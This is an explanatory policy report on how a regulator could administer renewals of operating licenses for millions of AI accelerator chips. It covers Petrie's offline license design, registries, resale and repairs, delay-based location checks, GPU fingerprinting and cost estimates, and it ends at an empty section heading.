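# Administering the renewal of operating licenses for millions of AI accelerators

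## What an operating license for an AI chip is and what renewing it involves

An operating license for an AI chip is a signed digital file that lets one specific chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new license. Several proposals would use these licenses to give a government some control over advanced chips after they are sold. As of December 2026, no government requires them, though the engineering is fairly well developed. Such a system would also need an office to decide repeatedly, for a very large number of chips, who gets the next license.

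An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known examples are data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, such as the H100. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of these chips at once, so whoever controls the supply has some influence over who can build such models. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China since October 2022. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the general concern that irresponsible actors could use powerful AI systems to conduct mass surveillance, carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons. Politicians tend to describe the concern more narrowly. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted confidence that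 exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military," according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

Governments usually exercise control through export licenses, each of which permits an exporter to ship a controlled item to a named recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues them. Exporters of advanced AI chips need a license under current law, with no presumption that BIS will approve it, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

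An export license governs a chip's shipment but has no effect on whether the chip works. A chip resold to a forbidden customer computes just as well as it would in the data center named on the paperwork, and the government has to find it before it can act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

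An operating license applies to the chip itself, and each renewal requires a new decision. CNAS, a think tank, compared it to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and noted that similar hardware licenses already exist in some commercial settings. A government could also tie operating licenses to export licenses. One of CNAS's near-term suggestions was a software update that would do this for exported chips, using an early form of operating license, so that a chip in breach of its export license terms would eventually stop working.

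### Petrie's offline licensing design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described step by step how such a license could work. He took the idea from two January 2024 reports that surveyed a range of mechanisms, the CNAS one and another by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. His version is the simplest he thought a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it. It is a design on paper, and he called it a "somewhat opinionated best guess."

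The license is a small file containing the chip's identity, a license number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time closely. He wanted only to switch chips on or off, so he didn't need a finer measure of what they compute. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator should have. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which lets the chip confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file, but doesn't help anyone forge a license.

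The chip then runs through a loop:

1. At start-up, and whenever an allowance runs out, the chip searches its local memory for a license. It accepts a file only if the identity in it matches its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible quantity (a negative one fails), and the signature fits the regulator's public key.
2. If no file passes, the chip sends an error message requesting licenses and does no computation until someone supplies a valid one.
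3. If a file passes, the chip permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
4. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The rule about numbers keeps an owner from loading the same license twice, and the identity field keeps the owner from copying it to other chips. None of this needs a network connection, hence "offline." Without a connection, though, the regulator cannot recall a license once the chip has accepted it. The regulator can only withhold the next one, so the size of the allowance determines how long a chip can keep running after the regulator decides to stop renewing its license.

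Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running continuously at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible round figure for a data-center chip, would use that up in about 7.7 days. A license for a quarter of a year would need an allowance about twelve times larger. The safest place to record used licenses is a bank of tiny fuses inside the chip, which the chip can burn and nobody can restore. Short licenses let the regulator stop a chip sooner, but they use up the fuses faster, and existing chips may not have many to spare. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds. If a chip has 50 and burns one per license, the sample license would exhaust them in a little over a year of continuous running, while quarterly licenses would take twelve and a half years.

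In the basic design, a chip loses the unused part of its allowance when it powers off. If the power fails two weeks into a quarterly license, the owner loses eleven weeks of permitted use and needs another license immediately. Ideally, Petrie would let chips store several licenses to avoid needless interruptions. But the license files have no expiry date, so an owner who had saved enough of them could keep computing long after the regulator had stopped approving licenses. Petrie therefore proposes that the regulator require proof that earlier licenses are used up before it issues more.

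He also sketched a variant for chips with no spare secure memory. Each time the chip starts up, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner forwards to the regulator to sign and return. An old reply won't work for a new request, so the chip doesn't need fuses to prevent reuse. However, no chip can restart without a reply from the regulator, and a data center coming back from an outage would send thousands of requests in one morning.

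Proof of a chip's state depends on attestation, a statement about the chip's identity or condition signed with a secret key held inside the chip. This reverses the roles in licensing, where the regulator signs and the chip checks. The regulator checks an attestation using a public key that the manufacturer keeps on record for each device. Petrie needed attestation first of all for firmware. Older firmware, validly signed by the manufacturer but without the licensing loop, would defeat the scheme if an owner could reinstall it. A one-way counter in the chip blocks the return to old versions, and an attestation shows that the counter has moved. An attestation can establish only what the chip can measure about itself, which does not include the name of the company currently renting it.

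It is uncertain how well the mechanism would withstand a determined owner. Petrie conceded that a firmware-only version is vulnerable to physical attacks, but argued that these might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. That argument seems reasonable for smugglers but weaker for states. CNAS pointed out that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of these security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licenses at will, so Petrie suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The manufacturer's key needs the same protection, since its holder could sign firmware that omits the licensing loop.

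He roughly estimated that a firmware version could reach chips within a year, including chips already sold, with a more secure hardware version following in two to four years. He inferred from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has the necessary security features, but did not know how much secure memory it has left. He also said that both versions could use identical license files and the same approval process. If that is right, the administrative problem is much the same however secure the licensing mechanism turns out to be.

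### What the design leaves to the regulator

Petrie acknowledged that he had little to offer on the approval process. He did not specify which organization would make the decisions, but advised against the chip manufacturers because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Manufacturers could still deliver the approved files from their existing servers. Owners would collect the identities of their chips and submit them through a web portal or, in the simplest case, by email. The application could "optionally" require information about the owner, the location and the purpose of use. If the regulator verified that the owner was authorized to use the chips, it would generate the licenses.

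The paper does not explain how the regulator would verify this, or what should happen when the evidence is missing or contradictory. Those omissions are reasonable for an engineering paper, but they leave most of the work to the office that would run the scheme. In this report, the licensor is that office, and the operator is the company or institution that runs the chips and applies for renewal.

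The evidence that Petrie and CNAS mention, some of it only in passing, can be grouped into a renewal file with four parts. The attested location is a statement, signed with the chip's own key, that supports a claim about where the chip is. The usage report covers how much work the chips have done since the last renewal and, if the licensor demands it, what kind of work. The end-user declaration is the operator's account of who uses the chips and for what purpose. Inspection results record what inspectors found at the site, especially whether the chips were there and whether anyone had tampered with them.

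No single part of a renewal would be enough to base a decision on. A chip can be in the right building while a forbidden customer rents it remotely, and accurate location evidence would not reveal that. An inspector who counts the racks probably would not notice it either. The operator's declaration might reveal it, depending on whether the operator is honest and knows who its customer is.

The number of decisions matters as much as their difficulty. Imagine 5 million chips at 2,000 sites, run by 400 operators and renewed four times a year. This fleet would need 20 million license files a year, or about 237 million if the allowances were the size of Petrie's sample and the chips ran constantly. Computers can easily produce that many signatures, but judging the evidence behind them is harder. If the licensor wrongly refuses a renewal, an operator who met the conditions loses the use of its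 chips. A wrongly granted renewal lets an operator who didn't meet them keep computing for another quarter, because nobody can recall a license before it runs out.

### Where the law stands

The pending bill closest to such a regime is the US Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to a bill tracker, The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In May the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would add work for BIS equivalent to ten full-time employees, which suggests how modest the plan is compared with licensing individual chips.

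A full text followed in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, offered to add the Act to the House version of the annual defense bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to, or moved within, a foreign country. The term includes periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for (company certificates, which need not involve cryptography), and location checks that exchange signals between the chip and a server at a known place. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so some exporters might comply without adding any new function to the chip. The Secretary could also keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered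 chip abroad. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

A renewal file would use much of this information, but the consequence of a bad result is quite different. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the chip keeps running, though the final rule may require someone to tell BIS after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

The June text stops short of banning mechanisms that disable chips. It provides only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a device from working outside a set area). An operating license that halts a chip would seem to fit that description, so the Act would not oblige anyone to introduce one. It is less clear whether the Act would prevent a Secretary from requiring one. The same text orders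 later assessments of methods to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, lets the Secretary require enhanced mechanisms based on those assessments, and leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers unchanged.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that an earlier Senate version of the bill required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of modifying what the chips can do. It also warned that attackers could use a security mechanism to disrupt or disable chips entirely. The June text does not explicitly require such a study.

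The Act is not yet law. In July, unnamed sources expected the Senate's defense bill to include it, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, a sponsor of the Act. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills in the final package, including the Chip Security Act, and described the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of December 4, the leaders had not released the package, so it was unclear whether the clause on kill switches would remain.

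Nvidia is introducing tracking through its own terms of business, although no statute requires it. On November 30, it announced that "neocloud" providers (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits.

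## What one renewal covers: a chip, a site or an operator

Petrie's license is a file for one chip, but the licensor can decide on many chips at once. For each renewal, the licensor weighs the evidence and approves or refuses, and license files then put an approval into effect. One decision can cover a single chip, all the chips at a site, or everything an operator runs. If the licensor approves a data center with 2,500 chips, a computer can sign the 2,500 files a moment later.

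The number of renewal decisions per year is the number of units multiplied by the number of renewals per year. For the example fleet of 5 million chips, with four renewals a year, the choice of unit changes the number of decisions by a factor of more than ten thousand.

| Unit of decision | Units in the example fleet | Decisions per year | Files released by one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 5,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 1 |
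| Site | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| Operator | 400 | 1,600 | 12,500 on average |

Renewing by chip, by site or by operator produces the same 20 million files, but the number of decisions differs. Over 250 working days, deciding by chip means 80,000 decisions a day, which only software could make. Deciding by site means 32 a day, few enough for a small office to at least read.

A licensor could approve a site for a quarter but release the files in roughly weekly installments, using Petrie's sample allowance. It would issue many more files but still make only 8,000 site decisions a year. If evidence of smuggling turned up in the third week, the licensor could withhold the remaining installments instead of waiting for the quarter to end. But each installment uses up one of the chip's fuses.

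### How the example compares with the real stock of chips

The example fleet uses round numbers for illustration. The best public estimates of the real fleet come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this count of deliveries doesn't subtract retired chips, leaves out smaller makers and includes chips that may not be running yet, and most of the estimates behind it have uncertainty ranges spanning about a factor of two.

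The number must be considerably higher by now, since Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in a news story that the world is on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. This is probably too high, because it assumes the count doubles every nine months. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling refers to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year, so the number of chips sold is probably also growing closer to 1.6 times a year.

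A regime limited to exported chips would be much smaller than a worldwide one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the United States' share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. If the 20 million chips were spread in the same proportions, about 5.6 million would be outside the United States, and 3.6 million outside both countries. The example fleet is therefore about the right size for a regime that exempts American data centers, as the Chip Security Act does, but a worldwide regime would cover at least four times as many chips.

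This conversion is rough, because a licensor has to count chips and Epoch AI's geographic shares measure computing power. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production* dataset, the 416,458 TPU v5e chips sold in the first quarter of 2024 have the computing power of about 82,700 H100s. A licensor that covered both models would therefore issue about five times as many files for v5e chips as for H100s with the same total computing power. Leaving out the weaker models would greatly reduce the number of files, but it would reduce the number of site decisions by less.

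The example's least realistic assumption is that every operator has the same number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and its *Who owns the world's compute?* put Google's share at around 25 percent. The remaining owners include research institutions, companies that buy their own chips and dozens of neoclouds. If five operators held two-thirds of the example fleet, they would have about 667,000 chips each, and the other 395 would average about 4,200. Ownership outside the United States may be less concentrated, but the licensor would still learn little about the operators it dealt with from an average of 12,500 chips each.

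### What each unit misses

Approving a whole site can renew the licenses of chips that are no longer there. Suppose 25 of a site's 2,500 chips are missing, and the licensor approves the site because it is satisfied with the other 2,475. If it signs a license file for every chip on the site's list, the operator receives valid licenses for the missing 25 and can email them to wherever those chips are now. The same 1 percent loss at every site would total 50,000 chips, enough to fill twenty sites. The licensor can reduce the problem by releasing files only for chips that have recently produced an attestation. But a missing chip can still reply over the internet, so the licensor also needs evidence of where it is.

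Refusing a renewal does the most damage when it covers a whole operator. An average operator in the example has five sites. If one of them has sold chips to a forbidden customer and the licensor refuses the operator, 12,500 chips stop, including 10,000 at sites where nobody did anything wrong. Refusing one of the five largest operators would stop 13 percent of the fleet. A licensor might well be reluctant to do that, and a large operator would know it. But some evidence, such as who owns the company, concerns the whole operator, and dishonesty at one site is a reason to look harder at the other four.

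Deciding each chip's renewal separately avoids both problems, but it splits up related evidence. The same end-user declaration would appear in 2,500 separate files. If forty chips from the same shipment stop responding in the same week, they may well be on their way to another country. A licensor that looked at each chip alone would treat these as ordinary faults, because a single chip that stops responding has probably broken.

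The most workable arrangement is probably to decide renewals by site, withhold files from individual chips where something is wrong, and keep the power to suspend a whole operator for serious misconduct. Reviewing each operator once a year would add only 400 decisions. But exceptions for individual chips could easily outnumber all the other decisions. If one chip in a thousand needed individual attention each quarter, there would be 20,000 cases a year, two and a half times the number of site decisions.

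Exempting small sites would reduce the number of renewals but could leave parts of large training runs unlicensed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered excluding data centers with few chips, but warned that developers can increasingly spread one training run across several sites. They gave 5,000 chips as an example of how many a site might contribute to such a run. Every site in the example fleet has half that number. An exemption would also encourage operators to divide their chips among smaller buildings.

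### The registry

Whichever unit it chooses, the licensor needs a list of which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because covert sites may be hard to detect while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They would first establish where the chips are, for example through self-reports and inspections, and then keep monitoring them.

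*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance chip when it is made and recording its owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that follows each chip until its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari rates such a registry as "near-term," meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari is more cautious than Petrie about licenses that disable a chip when they expire, and rates them as still requiring research and development.

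For license renewal, each chip's database entry would need at least its identity and public key, its model, owner, operator and site, the number of its last license, and its status (running, spare, in transit or retired). Five million entries make a fairly small database, but it would be difficult to fill it accurately and keep it accurate.

Existing government records would be only a start. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that customers buy directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors, who mostly sell to scattered smaller resellers. BIS has quantities and end users from license applications and export filings, but these total past shipments and don't show what is at a site today. Its general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs, although companies in its Data Center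 Validated End User program must keep them.

Chips that have already been smuggled are even harder to list. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. A registry might show the last lawful buyer of those chips, but their current owners would have no reason to correct it and would not install firmware that made the chips depend on a license. Licensing would therefore do much more to prevent future smuggling than to control chips already smuggled.

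The entry should be tied to the secret key inside the chip, because a printed serial number is too easy to copy. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, who allegedly used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped illegally to China. A non-working replica can't use the original chip's key to sign an attestation.

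Even a well-designed registry relies on reports from companies that sometimes have reasons to lie. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends routine audits by certified third parties and automatic flags, for instance when a chip registered to one lab starts reporting from another region. It warns that without credible checks, such systems risk becoming "symbolic rather than operational." The flags will also catch many honest operators unless the registry has rules for chips that change hands, break or move for ordinary reasons.

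### Resale, repair, moves and split ownership

An owner might sell a chip six weeks into a thirteen-week license. In Petrie's basic design, a buyer who powers the chip off to move it to another building will need a new license. If the chip stays plugged in and only its ownership changes, the buyer gets seven weeks of computing that the licensor never approved for that buyer. Chips that can store several licenses would make this worse, because the seller could also hand over unused license files. A sensible rule would require the seller and the buyer to register the transfer beforehand, and would bar the licensor from issuing more files until it had reviewed the buyer.

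Such a rule would give the licensor leverage over resale that export law does not provide. Under current US rules, according to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert it. Foreign resellers are liable too, but tracking chips through their records may be impractical without their governments' cooperation. With an operating license, the final owner eventually has to apply to the licensor, however many companies handled the chip.

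Repairs are more routine, and there would be many of them. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Delta's engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to repair faults in their own memory. If operators of the example fleet replaced half a percent of their chips each year, an assumed rate, they would make 25,000 swaps a year, or about three per site per quarter. Most site renewals would then cover at least one chip that wasn't there at the last renewal.

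When a chip fails, its license won't work in the replacement. Waiting for the next quarterly decision would leave the new chip idle for up to three months. If the licensor has approved the site for 2,500 running chips, it can issue a license file for the replacement the same day and mark the failed chip's identity as retired. An operator who falsely reports a failure to sell the chip gains little, because a retired identity gets no more licenses. A manufacturer that refurbishes the chip has to register it again.

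Many faults need only a restart. On Delta, errors in the links between GPUs occurred about every 6.9 hours across the system, and engineers had to reset the GPU or reboot the server to clear them. Cui and colleagues also describe a fault that took a server out of use for 23 hours. If a repair cuts the power, the basic design would require another license file mid-quarter. The site's existing approval should cover that file so that the licensor doesn't have to make new decisions about reboots.

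Deciding renewals by site can fail when an operator moves chips. If an operator moves a rack of 72 chips from one of its data centers to another, the first site is 72 chips short and the second has 72 too many, while the operator's total is unchanged. If the two sites renew on different dates, a dishonest operator could show the same rack at both to hide the sale of 72 others. The registry prevents this only if it lists each chip's identity at one site at a time and the licensor checks identities as well as totals. Honest operators could give notice of a move so that it doesn't raise a flag. A move to another country should probably require a new decision, even when the operator stays the same.

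The most awkward case is a data center where the landlord, the chip owner and the user are three different firms. Epoch AI notes that AI companies sometimes share ownership with data center developers or outside investors through joint ventures, and that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing power they use. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its customers, which can add a fourth firm. In its statistics, Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, not to the AI lab that uses them.

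A licensor could adopt a similar rule and require the applicant to be the firm that controls the chips' firmware and can load the license files, which will often be the cloud company. The registry should also name the landlord, who can confirm which equipment is in the building, and the user, who knows what the chips are doing. If it named only the applicant, a forbidden customer could take over the computing without any change to the registry.

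When two unrelated operators share a building, refusing one operator's renewal shouldn't stop the other's chips, so the practical unit becomes one operator's chips at one site. If 500 of the 2,000 sites in the example each housed two operators, there would be 2,500 such units and 10,000 decisions a year instead of 8,000.

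## Attested location

A registry entry records where a chip is supposed to be, and attested location is evidence that the chip is there or nearby. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The chip signs the reply with its secret key. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be.

An address on a renewal form is an unverified claim by the operator. An internet address shows which network a connection came through, but an operator can route it through a machine in another country. A GPS reading can be accurate to about 3 meters, but the receiver needs a clear satellite signal, which is hard to get inside a metal rack in a data center. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers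 who faked them with about $200 of equipment. A chip could sign a GPS reading, but the signature would prove only that the chip had received it.

IAPS thought GPS and internet addresses were probably good enough for companies very worried about getting caught, but not for anyone with a stronger incentive to cheat. It favored measuring network delay, which is less precise but harder to fake.

### How a delay limits the distance

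Delay-based verification needs a landmark, a server whose position the licensor has confirmed. A single check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key in the registry, and notes how much time has passed since it sent the challenge.
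4. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance.

The random number prevents an operator from replaying an old reply. The conversion depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Since the signal has to go there and back,

distance = speed × time / 2

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 km in a vacuum in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fiber is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. The vacuum limit holds whatever equipment the operator has. The fiber limit is more useful, but it assumes that the signal had no faster route. Each millisecond the chip spends on signing adds 100 km to the fiber limit.

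IAPS worked through an example with real network delays and a landmark in Osaka. The one-way delay to a data center in Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds. At fiber speed, that means a chip there must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. The one-way delay to a data center in Shanghai was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. Shanghai and Tokyo are both within that distance of Osaka, so the licensor couldn't tell a chip smuggled to Shanghai from a chip in Tokyo with a very slow connection.

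The choice of speed matters even for the honest chip. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo reply gives a distance limit of about 1,400 km, and a circle of that radius includes part of China.

### Why a slow reply proves so little

A fast reply shows that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't establish whether it is near or far. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because an operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

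A chip in its declared location can still respond slowly because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The formula converts 356 milliseconds into a distance limit of 35,600 km, which covers every point on Earth. After a moderate amount of testing with real delays, IAPS had the impression that checks using the vacuum speed might wrongly fail nearby chips more than half the time. IAPS did not measure this rate, but the possibility is a serious warning for anyone who wants to stop chips because of a failed check.

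The precision of a delay-based location check depends heavily on where the landmarks are. In one test, Alpay and Alpay measured the delay between a rented GPU server in Sofia and 30 landmarks. The smallest resulting circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which was enough to reject nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

Results were much better with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. For a server with an Nvidia B200, a recent data-center chip, 169 devices responded. One reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its own registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the server was at most 79 km away from it. For an older V100 chip, which had no good landmark that close,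 the result was 270 km. The devices in the B200 test timed the server's network connection, not a signed reply from the GPU, so 44 km is the precision a good network allows, and a complete license check might be less precise.

Determined operators could also interfere with the timing or the landmarks. IAPS expected that motivated, sophisticated adversaries could probably get around the check, but that it would still deter most others and occasionally catch a careless adversary.

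### What a licensor could require

The licensor must first choose a time limit for each landmark. If the nearest forbidden territory is 1,000 km from the landmark, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is outside it, assuming signals travel at fiber speed. If the border is 100 km away, roughly the distance from Gdansk in Poland to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, the limit falls to 1 millisecond. Operators in South America could therefore pass easily with only a few landmarks on the continent, while an operator near a restricted country would need a nearby landmark and a good connection to it.

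Repeating the measurement is the cheapest way to help honest operators. Only fast replies are informative, so the licensor can keep the fastest and ignore the rest. An unsigned design note that builds on the IAPS paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row, repeating the check over hours or days, and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Taking 20 measurements of each of the example fleet's 5 million chips four times a year would mean 400 million measurements a year, or about 13 a second, which a modest set of servers could handle.

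Repeating a measurement helps when the delay comes from temporary congestion, but not when it comes from an indirect route. If an operator's traffic always passes through another country, every attempt will be about equally slow. The design note proposes that landmarks regularly measure the delays among themselves to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. It would set the maximum distance for a given delay so that about 95 percent of the observed distances fall below it. This limit would be tighter than one based on the speed of light alone, but it would no longer be physically guaranteed. About one measurement in twenty would come from farther away than the limit.

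A nearby landmark is a better remedy for a bad route. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding a tamper-resistant security processor to AI chips, notes that a landmark very close to the chip could make the measurement highly precise. Precision of 1 km would require timing accurate to 10 microseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. If the landmark were inside the operator's building, the licensor would also have to make sure nobody moved or altered it.

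Without a nearby landmark, a delay measurement can't distinguish between neighboring sites. If an operator has two data centers 30 km apart and moves a rack of 72 chips from one to the other, a measurement accurate to 44 km won't reveal the move. It can show that the chips are in the right country and perhaps the right metropolitan area, but not that they are at the site listed in the registry.

The licensor could also set a pass mark for the whole site. The 2,500 chips at a typical site in the example share a building and probably a network connection, so a poor connection would make them all fail. If 2,475 reply in time and 25 don't, the connection is evidently good enough, and the 25 failures need another explanation. With a pass mark of 99 percent, the licensor could renew the site but withhold license files from those 25 chips until each one replied in time.

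A passed check shows where a chip was at one moment, but a quarterly license lasts another thirteen weeks. Under Petrie's basic design, though, anyone who unplugged the chip and shipped it abroad would need a new license file, and the licensor could demand another location check before issuing it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based checks can't track chips in transit or storage, but this matters less in a licensing regime because those chips aren't computing.

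The location check requires a network connection, so it gives up one advantage of Petrie's design, which works offline. Firewalls normally block the messages that a landmark would send, so chip owners would have to reconfigure their networks, according to the design note. Some operators may have good security reasons to keep their chips off the internet. The licensor would have to accept other evidence from them, such as a physical inspection, or refuse to license isolated systems.

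### Checking which chip replied

The timing is useless if another device can answer for the chip. Most AI chips can't carry out the exchange alone, according to the design note, so the server's main processor would handle it. That processor must be able to pass on signed messages but not produce them. The chip's key must also stay secret, even from someone with physical access to the chip.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes an attempt to identify GPUs without a key. Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect. The program makes a GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they get there, which varies from one GPU to another. The landmark supplies a number that changes the conditions of the race, so an operator can't just resend a stored result.

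In one test, a fingerprinting program ran on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, ten times for each of two starting numbers. Eight of the ten runs served as the registered fingerprints, and the other two were matched against them to try to identify the GPU. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

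This result is promising, but it comes from only 24 GPUs. Renewing a license is also a different task from picking the closest match among them, because the licensor must decide whether a fingerprint is close enough to the one on file for a particular chip. Tee and Happel found that the same GPU occasionally produced quite different fingerprints. They said further work would have to test many more GPUs, check that fingerprints survive aging, transport and temperature changes, and establish that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to fake its fingerprint.

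Speed is another difficulty, because each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by just 1 percent, the 29 milliseconds of uncertainty would correspond to 2,900 km in fiber, so the fingerprint would need much steadier timing before the same reply could also show where the chip was. The scheme also records each chip's fingerprints before sale, so it would not cover chips already in use unless someone could register them reliably later.

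Alpay and Alpay used a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. It stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy use. It distinguished two GPUs perfectly, but they were different Nvidia products. A licensor facing 2,500 chips of the same model needs to tell them apart, a problem Alpay and Alpay left to earlier research. For now, a licensor would have to rely mainly on the keys, perhaps with fingerprints as a second check on suspicious sites.

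### Nvidia's software and the likely cost

Developers have demonstrated a basic version of delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. This suggests a licensor could rent many of its landmark servers instead of building them.

Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that helps data center operators monitor the performance, temperature and power use of their GPUs. According to TechSpot, the customer installs and manages a program that sends data to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform. The software also estimates a GPU's location from the communication delay between it and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that this is about as accurate as locating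 a GPU by its internet address. That would usually be enough to identify the country but not the building.

Neoclouds outside the United States will have to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, only about 2 percent of the size of the example fleet. A licensor might also hesitate to depend on measurements from the company that sells the chips. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

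Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The landmark estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. For the example fleet, the landmarks would cost between 50 cents and $2.50 per chip per year, which is trivial for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

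IAPS had earlier estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. It assumed at most several dozen landmarks, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year, because the system only had to establish that chips were outside restricted countries. A licensor that intended to stop chips from working would want more landmarks to avoid failing honest operators, so the higher estimate is probably the better guide. That estimate covers only firmware and servers, not the staff who would investigate failed checks. CSET described the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial."

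### The dispute over feasibility

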